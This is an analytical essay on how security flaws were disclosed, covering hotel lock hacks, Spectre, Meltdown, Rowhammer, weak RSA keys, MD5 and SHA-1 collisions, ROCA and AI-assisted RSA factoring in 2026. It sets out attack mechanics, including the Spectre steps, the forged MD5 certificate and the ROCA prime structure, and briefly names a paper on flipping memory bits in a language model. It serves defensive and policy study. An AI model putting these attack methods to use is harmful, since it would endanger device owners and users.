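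Thieves soon used the flaw in Onity's hotel locks. In September 2012 a burglar robbed guests at a Hyatt in Houston, and another, who had learned of the flaw from the news, later robbed hotel rooms in several states. Onity offered hotels a free plug for the lock's socket but initially expected many to pay for new circuit boards. The Houston hotel filled its locks' sockets with epoxy putty after the thefts.

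The putty shows that m could have been high. A hotel could protect a door cheaply and without Onity's help if somebody told the manager and the manager cared enough to act. But the guests, who lost their laptops, could not plug the sockets themselves or easily tell whether the hotel had. The burglaries also fit the assumption that private exposure is less harmful, because these thieves did not need to know how to analyze a lock once Brocious had done it.

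Silence would also have carried some risk, because Brocious's former company had sold the technique to a firm that trains locksmiths before the talk. Nobody can say how many burglaries would have followed from that sale alone. A private warning to Onity and the large hotel chains, with publication some months later, would at least have let managers plug the sockets before thieves had the software. The lack of a quick hardware fix was a poor reason to skip that step.

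Lennert Wouters, Ian Carroll and their colleagues chose to disclose more slowly when they found a flaw in Saflok locks, made by the Swiss company Dormakaba. An attacker with any card from a hotel, even an expired one, could forge a pair of cards that opened every door there. The team told Dormakaba in September 2022. About three million doors in 131 countries had the affected locks. Most were not connected to a network, so technicians had to update or replace them one at a time. Hotels also needed new cards and new front-desk software.

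Dormakaba began the upgrades in November 2023. When the team went public in March 2024, 36% of the locks had been updated or replaced. The team described the attack and its effects but withheld the details a thief would need to copy it. Carroll told Wired that someone else might work out the attack and use it before people knew about the danger, a concern that corresponds to r in the model.

If every hotel had kept upgrading at the pace of those first few months, u would have been slightly above 1. The later pace was probably slower, since the most willing hotels tend to go first. Waiting until the last lock was upgraded would have meant not telling guests about the flaw for years, and possibly forever if some hotels never paid for the work.

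The team knew of no real attacks when it published, but this is weak evidence that there had been none. Aitel's chair is a poor guide here because a guest whose laptop disappears may blame the cleaner, and a forged card leaves the lock undamaged. The two cases alone also can't show how much withholding the details achieved, because Dormakaba had a year and a half of warning while Onity had none, and a Saflok card was harder to forge than an Onity lock was to open.

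Publication let guests at hotels with Saflok locks take precautions. They could use a free phone app to check whether their keycard was of the older type, which suggested that the hotel had not yet upgraded. A guest with an old card could keep valuables out of the room and fasten the door chain at night.

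## Telling makers first when processors and memory are flawed: Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer

The researchers who broke the Saflok locks had only one maker to tell, but a flaw in the way processors work concerns chip designers, computer makers, cloud providers and the companies behind operating systems and browsers. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), a notice about Spectre and Meltdown, lists 36 vendors as affected. None of them could repair the chips already in use, but many could make the flaws harder to exploit if they had time to prepare. A seven-month embargo gave them that time.

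### How a processor leaks data

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, a modern processor predicts which way the program will go and starts running those instructions, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results. But some of what it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data that is much faster to read than main memory.

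Spectre attacks recover secrets from what stays in the cache. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, give an example of vulnerable code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The attacker supplies x, and the first line checks that it lies within the array. The attack then has five steps.

1. The attacker sends valid values of x until the processor predicts that the check will pass.
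2. The attacker sends an x that points past the end of the array to a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory. The attacker has also pushed array1_size out of the cache, so the check is slow.
3. While it waits, the processor runs the second line. It reads the secret byte, multiplies it by 256 and loads the entry of array2 at that position. If the byte is the letter A, stored as 65, the processor loads entry 16,640.
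4. The check fails and the processor discards y, but the loaded entry remains in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible entries. The fast one reveals the byte.

In another version, the attacker trains the processor to predict the wrong destination for a jump, so it briefly runs a piece of the victim's code that the attacker chose. Kocher and colleagues made Spectre work on Intel, AMD and Arm-based processors. They also wrote an attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read the memory of the browser running it.

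Meltdown lets ordinary programs read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. For speed, operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's memory map and relied on the processor to block access. Vulnerable Intel processors blocked a forbidden read too late, when the instructions after it could already have used the secret value and left a trace in the cache. On Linux and Apple's OS X, according to *Meltdown* (2018), the kernel's map covered all of the computer's physical memory, so any program could read all of it. CERT/CC describes Meltdown code as mostly universal, whereas an attacker has to tailor Spectre to each victim.

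### What makers could still change

Operating system developers could stop Meltdown without changing the chip by using kernel page-table isolation (KPTI). KPTI removes nearly all of the kernel from the memory map while an ordinary program runs, so an attacker can't use Meltdown to read it. KPTI does not help against Spectre. For the version of Spectre in the example, programmers can add instructions that make the processor wait at risky checks, though this loses the speed gained from prediction. For the version that uses jumps, Intel and AMD could change the processor's microcode, a layer of rewritable low-level instructions inside the chip, so that operating systems could restrict the predictions.

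A new chip can block the forbidden read in time, and Linux leaves KPTI off on processors that report they are immune to Meltdown. Spectre is harder to design out because processors get much of their speed from prediction. At a conference panel described in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018), the hardware designer Andrew Huang suggested that buyers might have to accept a slowdown of 2% to 20% for truly secure designs. Researchers were still proposing defenses in August 2026, when *dfence* (2026) described finer-grained barriers to speculation.

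Early measurements of how much the fixes slowed computers varied widely. KPTI slows a program mainly when the program calls the kernel, because the processor then has to switch memory maps and refill a cache of addresses. *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017) put the slowdown at about 5%. One test of a command that adds up the size of files showed a 50% slowdown. Amazon found that a patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, according to Daniel Gruss, who helped write the original version of KPTI. SlashGear's *Google Reveals CPU Security Flaw Meltdown And Spectre Details* reported that Intel expected a slowdown of at most 2% for the average user but accepted that unusual workloads might slow by as much as 30%.

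These figures are compatible because a home computer calls the kernel much less often than a busy server does. The 50% test also ran on an AMD processor, and Linux soon disabled KPTI by default on AMD chips. For a large data center, even a 5% slowdown could mean buying more servers.

### Seven months of secrecy

On June 1, 2017, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm. Intel told Microsoft soon afterward. Arm mostly licenses designs to other chip companies. Within ten days, it told the customers that develop their own processors from its architecture. It did not tell customers that use its finished designs until January 2018 because, according to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018), from Arm's chief marketing officer, they did not need to create their own mitigations.

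Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have passed at the end of August. The team extended it because the flaws and their mitigations were complex, and the companies eventually agreed to disclose the flaws on January 9, 2018.

The large companies could also work on a Meltdown fix in public by improving a Linux change called KAISER, later renamed KPTI, and giving the original reason for it. Gruss and his colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria had written KAISER to stop programs from finding out where the kernel sat in memory. The Graz team did not yet know about Meltdown, but KAISER blocked it too.

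Many Linux maintainers did not know the real reason either. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the stable versions, said some kernel developers first heard rumors on October 25, according to Linux Today's *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown Spectre Response*. Intel sent computer makers a confidential memo on November 29, The Register reported in *Intel alerted computer makers to chip flaws on Nov 29* (2018).

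By then, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were putting so much effort into the Graz researchers' patch that the researchers suspected a much larger flaw. On December 3, their own tests showed that Meltdown worked. Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus Technology had found it a few days earlier while following up a blog post by the researcher Anders Fogh. Both teams told Intel, which replied on December 13 that others had already reported the flaw, according to a chronology in the Taipei Times (2018).

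On December 20, Corbet wrote that KPTI had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure". Linux developers would normally debate such a deep change for years, but they were accepting this one within months. On January 1, in *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), the blogger python sweetness noted that someone had removed comments from the code, documentation was missing, and employees of Intel, Amazon and Google were on the mailing list. The blogger concluded that there was an embargoed hardware flaw, but wrongly guessed that it might involve Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips.

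The Register reported on January 2 that Intel's processors had a serious flaw. Google published the next day, six days earlier than planned. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explains that public reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of exploitation.

The embargo thus partly undermined itself, because outsiders could infer where to look from the work on a defense. The exposure model in the previous section doesn't capture this, since it assumes that rediscovery happens at a steady rate whatever the finder does. Any flaw that requires a large change to open-source software will have this problem, and it gets worse as the deadline approaches and the work speeds up.

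Hiding the work also caused problems. Developers had no innocent explanation they could give publicly for the Spectre patches, so they wrote them in secret. Corbet told the conference panel that those patches were in poor shape when the embargo broke, and that some did not fix what they were supposed to.

Several updates did harm. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) lists Intel microcode that made computers unstable and Windows updates that stopped some AMD machines from starting. The first Meltdown update for Windows 7 was worse than the flaw, because it mistakenly let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Manion, who led vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, blamed the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, the lack of lead time.

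### CERT/CC's advice to replace the processor

Nobody had told CERT/CC about the flaws before they became public. In its first notice, it wrote, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware." A day later, it dropped that advice and told people to install updates. An Intel spokeswoman, who had alerted reporters to the change, said CERT/CC had corrected some inaccuracies. CERT/CC said it wanted to give accurate, actionable advice and was still learning about the flaws. VentureBeat's *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU* (2018) suggested a simpler reason, that there might be no unaffected processors to buy.

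The original statement was largely right about the cause. Manion told the Senate in July that fully resolving most of the flaws would require newly designed processors. But the statement was useless as advice to someone with a vulnerable computer in January 2018. The notice now says that replacing processors already in use is impractical and recommends considering the flaws when buying new systems. With a week's warning, CERT/CC might have distinguished between computers in use and new purchases the first time.

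### Who got time to prepare

In January 2018, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked seven technology companies how they had run the embargo and why they had left out hospitals, manufacturers and energy companies, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). The companies replied that Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting them. None had warned CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Intel saw no need to tell the authorities because it knew of no attacks, ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports.

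At a Senate hearing on July 11, Senator John Thune, the committee's chairman, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government early, while some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had received advance notice. Senator Bill Nelson called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018).

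The companies had a reason to hesitate before telling governments, which may use early notice of a flaw to spy. A company that sells worldwide also has to decide which governments to tell. Manion suggested choosing those that could be trusted to keep the embargo and use the information only for defense. Microsoft already had a program that gave qualifying governments five days' notice, but these flaws became public six days ahead of schedule, before that notice was due.

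Many smaller organizations also got little or no notice. The developers of FreeBSD and related operating systems learned of the flaws around Christmas, about 11 days before publication. According to eWeek, Kroah-Hartman said that Debian, a widely used version of Linux run by volunteers, "was not allowed to be part of the disclosure". Katie McLaughlin's employer, the small cloud company Divio, found out from the public announcement and had to put its customers' sites into read-only mode while it waited for fixes. Corbet worried that early notice would give the largest cloud providers a commercial advantage.

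Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought it was too secretive. CERT/CC usually tells a wider group, and he knew of only a few leaks by organizations it had told, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He also thought a case this large was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo.

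The length of the embargo is easier to defend than the choice of whom to tell. Kees Cook, a Linux developer at Google, pointed out that if the flaws had become public in July 2017, users would have waited months for any fix. But the known clues to the flaws came from public code, so leaving out Debian and the smaller cloud companies did nothing to hide them. Telling these groups in early December would have given them a month to prepare. It would also have added some risk of a leak, but the secret was already getting out by then.

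Huang questioned whether secrecy worked against the most capable attackers. He thought government spies had probably learned of the flaws by watching the channels the companies used to discuss them. If so, the embargo mostly kept the flaws secret from less capable attackers, who might still have done a great deal of damage with Meltdown.

The companies changed some of their practices. Arm told the US government about the next important variant before it became public, and gave affected customers about a month's notice. Kroah-Hartman credited Intel with fixing its process after kernel developers complained, according to LXer.

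### The flaws that followed

Paul Kocher compared the discovery of Spectre to opening a can of worms. CERT/CC announced two more variants in May 2018. A year later, *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) showed how to read data that the kernel had recently written, using a part of the processor that earlier attacks had not used. The Downfall and Inception attacks followed in August 2023. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that works on many AMD and some Intel processors. A customer renting a virtual machine could use it to steal secrets from the software running the machine.

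Embargoes have no standard length. Intel had known about Downfall for almost a year when it became public. By contrast, Google gave Intel its usual 90 days for Reptar, another processor flaw, as Hussin recounts in *The tale of Google's response to Reptar CPU vulnerability*.

### Rowhammer and its incomplete defenses

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the computer regularly refreshes every row. If a program accesses one row many thousands of times between refreshes, electrical interference can change the charge in the rows beside it, turning a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. This lets an attacker alter memory without permission to write to it.

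Makers cannot patch the memory cells. They can have the computer refresh its memory more often, which reduces speed and uses more power, or build defenses into new modules, the small boards that carry memory chips. Since 2014, researchers have repeatedly told makers about Rowhammer attacks, and makers have responded with defenses that later attacks defeated.

Yoongu Kim and colleagues described Rowhammer in 2014 in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. In 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google built working exploits that used it. One changed the tables that record which memory a program may use, giving an ordinary program control of the whole computer.

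For DDR4, the next generation of memory, makers added target row refresh (TRR), which looks for rows that a program is accessing suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbors. In 2020, TRRespass got past TRR in some modules by hammering more rows than TRR could track. In 2021, Blacksmith also varied how often and in what order it accessed each row.

According to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, makers then strengthened the defenses in DDR5 but kept the details secret, which led many people to believe they had solved the problem. The ZenHammer attack had little success against DDR5 in 2024. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues then worked out the hidden defenses by experiment and found gaps in them (*Phoenix*, 2026, first made public in September 2025). Their attack has to stay in step with thousands of memory refreshes to use those gaps. It took full control of an ordinary desktop computer in as little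 as 109 seconds.

| Attack or test | Memory | Tested | Bits flipped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | DDR3 | 129 modules | 110 |
| Seaborn and Dullien, 2015 | DDR3 | 29 laptops | 15 |
| TRRespass, 2020 | DDR4 | 42 modules | 13 |
| Blacksmith, 2021 | DDR4 | 40 modules | 40 |
| ZenHammer, 2024 | DDR5 | 10 modules | 1 |
| Phoenix, 2025 | DDR5 | 15 modules | 15 |

The table cannot show what share of the world's memory is vulnerable, because the modules were not chosen at random. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that all 15 modules in the Phoenix test came from one maker, SK Hynix, and that the team used only one type of AMD processor. Still, the two DDR4 results are a reason not to trust a module just because it passed a test. Most modules resisted TRRespass, but a year later Blacksmith flipped bits in every module tested.

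Rowhammer test results also depend on the processor. *ρHammer* (2025) reports averages of 995 and 2,291 bit flips a minute on two recent generations of Intel processors where earlier methods had produced none. Someone who tested memory on those computers with the earlier methods would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

The Phoenix team told makers about the attack on June 6, 2025, and published it, along with the code, about three months later. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack in the team's tests but slowed the computer by about 8.4%, according to Particle News' *Phoenix Rowhammer Attack Defeats DDR5 Protections Enabling Rapid Privilege Escalation*. For future memory, the team recommended counting how often a program activates each row instead of relying on samples. A longer embargo would have helped less here than it did with Spectre, because owners already had the main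 mitigation and no delay would have changed the modules in their computers. Designers of new memory could also use the details immediately.

Researchers have also found new ways to attack memory. *Thunderhammer* (2025) flips bits through a computer's USB-C port. GDDRHammer, a 2026 conference paper that *HammerSim* (2026) cites, attacks memory from modern graphics processors. *TFL* (2026) proposes flipping chosen bits in a large language model to change its output.

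### Attacks outside the laboratory

As far as is publicly known, nobody has traced a data theft to Spectre, Meltdown or Rowhammer. Joyce Kim told the Senate that researchers saw more malicious code aimed at Spectre and Meltdown after January 2018. That does not show that the code ever worked on a victim. Corbet mentioned rumors that someone had offered the flaws for sale before the announcement.

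The lack of known victims is only modest reassurance, because attacks are hard to detect. Arm cannot tell whether anyone has exploited Spectre or Meltdown on its processors, and reading a cache leaves little evidence. A bit flipped by Rowhammer can look like an ordinary memory error. It is also possible that few attacks have happened, since they usually require the attacker to already be running code on the target computer. A criminal who can do that on someone's laptop often has easier ways to steal a password.

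Anyone can run code on a shared cloud server by renting space on it. Manion considered these servers the most exposed and doubted that individual users would gain much from the updates. That exposure is a better reason than company size for the embargo's organizers to have told Amazon, Microsoft and Google early, but it applies equally to the small cloud providers they didn't tell.

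## Choosing what to withhold about weak keys and certificates

A computer with sound hardware can still be easy to impersonate if its cryptographic key is weak. A weak key can't be patched, so the owner has to replace it. Until then, whoever discovered the weakness has to decide how much to reveal to people who might break the key.

Websites, routers and identity cards use keys in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt, or to check a digital signature that only the private key could have made. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key includes a large number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute the private key.

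A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority (CA), that a public key belongs to a particular website, person or company. Browsers trust these organizations to check such claims.

A patch can correct the program that generates keys, but the keys the program has already made stay weak. The owner must generate a new key, get a new certificate and make sure others stop accepting the old one. Even then, someone who recorded old messages can sometimes decrypt them after breaking the old key.

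A discoverer can withhold four things:

- The affected keys. Anyone with a broken private key can impersonate its owner.
- The attack code. Without it, attackers have to write their own.
- The method. Courts sometimes get involved here, as when Volkswagen sued to stop a paper on the cipher in its car immobilizers.
- The name of the product. Owners may then not know that they have the flaw.

### A forged certificate, dated 2004

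To sign a certificate, a CA runs the text through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint. This is safe only if nobody can make a collision, meaning two different certificates with the same fingerprint. Researchers produced the first collisions for the hash function MD5 in 2004. By 2007, Marc Stevens could choose a different beginning for each of two files and still make them collide.

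Some CAs kept using MD5 anyway. At a conference in Berlin on December 30, 2008, a team of seven demonstrated the consequences. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, describe the attack:

1. They predicted the serial number and dates that the CA RapidSSL would put on a certificate a few days later.
2. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint, one for an ordinary website and one for a CA of their own. This took a little more than a day, mostly on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.
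3. They bought the website certificate at the right moment, and RapidSSL signed it.
4. They copied the signature onto their CA certificate. Browsers would now trust any website certificate that they signed.

The first three weekends failed, sometimes because another customer got the serial number first. The team spent $657 on certificates.

The team let anyone download the two certificates and check that the fingerprints matched, but kept the private key of its forged CA secret. It also dated the forged certificate August 2004, so browsers would reject it as expired even if someone stole the key. The team held back its improvements to the collision method until March 11, 2009, when they appeared in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5* (Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, 2009), and released the code in June.

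This worked well because a handful of companies could stop the attack. Finney (2008), in a mailing-list post, listed six CAs that still used MD5. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team had collected carried MD5 signatures, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those. RapidSSL's owner, Verisign, stopped using MD5 for new RapidSSL certificates almost immediately. Website owners could keep their existing certificates because the attack needs a specially prepared certificate request. The team estimated that experienced researchers would take at least a month to repeat its work, which was longer than RapidSSL needed to stop using MD5.

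The delay did not stop every attacker. In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, spyware that mainly infected computers in the Middle East. Its developers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate. Stevens analyzed the forgery and concluded that they had developed their own variant of the attack, so the details withheld in 2008 would probably have made little difference to them. The forgery worked because Microsoft was still using MD5 in a little-noticed licensing service after the Berlin talk.

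### Keys that share a prime

Forging the MD5 certificate took rare expertise. In 2012, two teams found RSA keys on the internet that almost any programmer could break.

Routers, firewalls and similar devices often generate a key when someone first switches them on, before they have gathered much randomness. Two of them may pick the same first prime and only then diverge, so that their keys share one prime. Take two toy public keys, 11,413 and 12,827. Euclid's ancient method finds their greatest common divisor by repeated division:

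```
12,827 =  1 × 11,413 + 1,414
11,413 =  8 ×  1,414 +   101
 1,414 = 14 ×    101 +     0
```

The last remainder before zero, 101, divides both numbers. The first is therefore 101 × 113 and the second 101 × 127. To find the first private key, the attacker multiplies 100 by 112, which gives 11,200. If the public exponent, the other part of the public key, is 3, the private key is 7,467, because 3 × 7,467 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11,200.

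Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the method is still fast. Comparing a million keys pair by pair would take about 500 billion such calculations, so the researchers used a shortcut that multiplies all the keys together and works from the product.

Arjen Lenstra, who had also worked on the MD5 forgery, and his colleagues published first, in February 2012. In *Ron was wrong, Whit is right*, they reported that 0.2% of the RSA keys they had collected offered no security. The other team could compute the private keys of about 0.5% of servers offering encrypted web connections. The percentages differ partly because Lenstra's team counted distinct keys and the other team counted servers.

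In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues found that 0.75% of certificates had the same key as another device's certificate because of poor randomness. They suspected that another 1.70% came from the same faulty products. Anyone who extracts the private key from one device can impersonate every other device with that key. Some of IBM's server management cards generated each key from two of the same nine primes, which allowed only 36 possible keys across all of these cards.

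Neither team published the private keys. Lenstra's team wrote to the email addresses it found in affected certificates, but most certificates had no useful contact details, and it decided to publish without reaching everyone. Heninger's team identified products from 54 manufacturers and notified the companies, according to its project page, *Widespread Weak Keys in Network Devices*. That summer it published its full paper, which named the products. It also released part of its source code and a website where owners could check a key.

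Keeping the private keys secret was right, but it gave little protection. Every server sends its public key to anyone who connects, and Euclid's method is in textbooks. After Lenstra's paper came out, a competent attacker could collect the keys and repeat the search. For those few months, withholding product names mostly kept owners from learning whether they had a vulnerable router.

In *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, Hastings, Fried and Heninger (2016) checked what makers and owners had done since 2012. Of 81 million distinct RSA keys collected in internet scans between July 2010 and May 2016, they factored more than 313,000, or about 0.4%. That percentage covers every key seen in six years, so comparing it with the 0.5% of servers in 2012 does not show whether the problem shrank.

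Several makers had published advisories, and Linux's developers had fixed a shortage of randomness at startup that contributed to the problem. But many makers seemed never to have produced a patch, and the team saw almost no sign that owners had installed the patches that did exist. The number of vulnerable devices from some makers rose after the warning, and several new products had the flaw.

In 2008, it emerged that Debian's version of the encryption software OpenSSL had been choosing from only 294,912 possible keys of each length. Debian fixed the program, but five years later 31,111 servers, or 0.34% of those using RSA for remote logins, still had one of these keys, according to *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017).

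The share of owners who eventually act, m in the earlier exposure model, was close to zero for small network devices. The main benefit of disclosure was that Linux and some makers stopped producing weak keys.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

In 2017, Matus Nemec, Marek Sys and colleagues found a flaw in RSA keys generated by chips from the German company Infineon. Governments used these chips in identity cards, and computer makers used them to protect disk encryption keys. The flaw is known as ROCA, after their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*.

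Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software took a shortcut. It considered only primes of the form

```
p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)
```

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a are numbers that the chip picks at random. Such primes are far less random than they look. An attacker can try values of a and use a method from the 1990s to recover the rest of the prime. The team estimated the cost for a 2,048-bit key, the length on Estonia's cards, at $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. That is too much for casual theft but affordable for someone with a valuable target.

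The same shortcut makes affected keys easy to recognize. For instance, they always leave a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, while only about one in five ordinary RSA keys do. Repeating the test with other small primes rules out almost every ordinary key.

The team told Infineon about the flaw on February 1 and announced it publicly on October 16. It released a tool that tests a public key for the flaw without breaking the key, but withheld the paper until October 30. Owners needed the tool because many other companies' products contained the flawed chips. Some owners could then replace their keys, but others had to replace the hardware. Yubico, which makes small login devices, sent customers new ones because it could not update the firmware on those already sold.

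The tool also showed attackers what was unusual about the keys. The cryptographers Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange used the public clues to reconstruct an attack before the paper came out, and later described this as a case study in how little a limited disclosure hides. The final two weeks of secrecy probably delayed only less skilled people.

The longer silence left Estonia less time to prepare. About 750,000 of its identity cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts and vote online. The authorities learned of the problem from the researchers on August 30, seven months after Infineon did. They told the public on September 5, without giving the technical details, and closed the online directory of cardholders' public keys to make it harder for attackers to find keys to factor.

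Replacing 750,000 cards would have taken much longer than the government had. The chips could also use elliptic-curve keys, which rely on different mathematics and did not have the flaw. Cardholders could get new keys and certificates over the internet or at a service point. On November 3, days after the paper appeared, the government suspended the certificates of cards that still had the old keys. It knew of no case of misuse.

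Estonia's response suggests that a card issuer can do a great deal within two months of a warning. If Infineon or the researchers had warned Estonia in the spring, it could have had the replacement software ready before the announcement. Each government told would have added to the risk of a leak, but only governments could replace their citizens' keys.

### Two files with one SHA-1 fingerprint

Many CAs adopted the hash function SHA-1 after MD5. On February 23, 2017, Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Producing them took the equivalent of about 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 110 years on one graphics processor.

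Google said it would wait 90 days before releasing the code for making such pairs of PDFs. Several projects that relied on SHA-1 had work to do in that time, though there was no single maker to prepare a patch. The researchers also released a program that detects files made with the attack. Git, the most widely used system for managing source code, included this program in a version released in May, about two weeks before the 90 days ended.

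The delay did less to hold back people who wanted colliding PDFs. With SHA-1, as with MD5, anyone can add the same data to the end of two colliding files and they will still collide. Google's team had designed the start of its files so that the differing part determined which picture appeared. Within days, other people had used the two published files to build tools that made new pairs with pictures the user chose, without repeating the 110 years of computing.

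A developer also accidentally disrupted the code repository of WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, by adding both files to test WebKit's defenses. Subversion, the program that managed the repository, treated files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint as identical. The MD5 team had demonstrated its attack with much less risk by backdating its certificate so that it had already expired, but there is no obvious way to make a PDF expire.

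Certificates were mostly safe by then. Certificate authorities had stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites at the start of 2016, and Chrome had stopped accepting them a month before the announcement.

### Old RSA keys in 2026

An RSA key can also be weak just because it is short. Devices that support only 1,024-bit keys are still in use, and two AI-assisted projects in September 2026 showed that these keys now offer little protection.

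Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu had factored an 862-bit number on September 3. Lu, who works at the software company Cognition, used GPUs and AI agents, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The previous record dated from February 2020. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to factor an 896-bit number. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and that Claude's role was to adapt existing software to run on GPUs.

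Lu and Weis could prove their results without exposing anyone because the numbers come from an old public challenge and nobody uses them as keys. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which anyone can multiply to check. Weis initially published few other details, but withholding those would not delay a well-equipped attacker for long, since the underlying software is public.

The standard formula for this factoring method's running time suggests that a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit key, or roughly 900 GPU-years. That would take a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs, the most Weis used at once. This rough estimate ignores the extra memory needed, but it fits Weis's view, reported in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), that many organizations with data centers could break a 1,024-bit key. By the same formula, a 2,048-bit key is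 about a billion times harder to factor than a 1,024-bit key.

In November, Google DeepMind and outside cryptographers published two papers on more efficient attacks against 1,024-bit keys. Antipov (2026) summarizes both in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. One describes how to forge a signature without finding the private key. The attacker first needs a signing device to sign about four billion pieces of data that the attacker has chosen. Another group's forgery in September took 1,380 core-years of computing. DeepMind's agents cut that to 391, mostly by improving the code and organizing the calculation better. They tested the attack on a software imitation of a signing device, with a problem whose answer they already knew.

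The other paper describes how to factor many keys together. The preparation would take about as much work as breaking one key, and each further key would then take about a thirtieth as much. Nobody has built this yet, and the estimate comes from a mathematical model. If the model is right, breaking each additional 1,024-bit key would take about as much work as factoring Weis's 896-bit number.

DeepMind published the methods in full, which seems right. Anyone can see how long a public key is, and US standards had already ruled out 1,024-bit keys for new signatures. Secrecy would mainly have hidden the falling cost of an attack from owners who were putting off a replacement. Some owners could also protect themselves at once, since the forgery does not work on a device that computes the hash itself. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports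 that longer keys remain secure, although *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (TechSpot, 2026) notes that the September forgery technique lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Full disclosure is harder to justify when owners have nothing safer to move to, which may also be true of the undisclosed weaknesses behind *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (Associated Press, 2026).

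### Which secrets delayed attackers

Discoverers should nearly always withhold broken private keys. Owners don't need anyone else's keys, and a testing service can tell them whether their own are broken. Withholding the keys in 2012 delayed attackers very little, because they could easily recompute them, but it did owners no harm.

Withholding the method or the code works when copying the attack takes longer than fixing the problem. That was true of MD5, where attackers needed a month or more and RapidSSL could respond within a day or so. With ROCA, eight months of secrecy probably did delay attackers, but the last two weeks added little because the testing tool had revealed the structure of the keys. The 90-day delay for SHA-1 helped Git, but the published PDFs already contained most of what a prankster needed. Before relying on such a delay, a discoverer should ask a colleague to reconstruct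 the attack from only the material meant for release.

Withholding a product's name mostly delays its owners. Attackers can scan the internet for weak keys without knowing who made the device, but few router owners would think to test their key unless somebody named the model. A short delay is reasonable while the maker prepares replacements, provided that the organizations that issue the keys are also told about the weakness. Naming the product may still achieve little for small network devices, since Hastings and colleagues found that owners rarely installed a patch even after the names were public.

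## Warning that cryptography is weak without saying how

The researchers who found weak RSA keys withheld some details but told the public which kind of key was weak. In December 2026, the US government and two AI companies warned that some of the internet's cryptography was weaker than people had believed and urged everyone to replace it, but they did not name the algorithm or describe the attack.

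### What the government and the companies announced

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that weaken some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve keys. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle signed a short pledge to support the guidance.

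The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's civilian cryptography standards, followed on December 3. NIST (2026) urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with critical systems. It did not name a weakened algorithm either.

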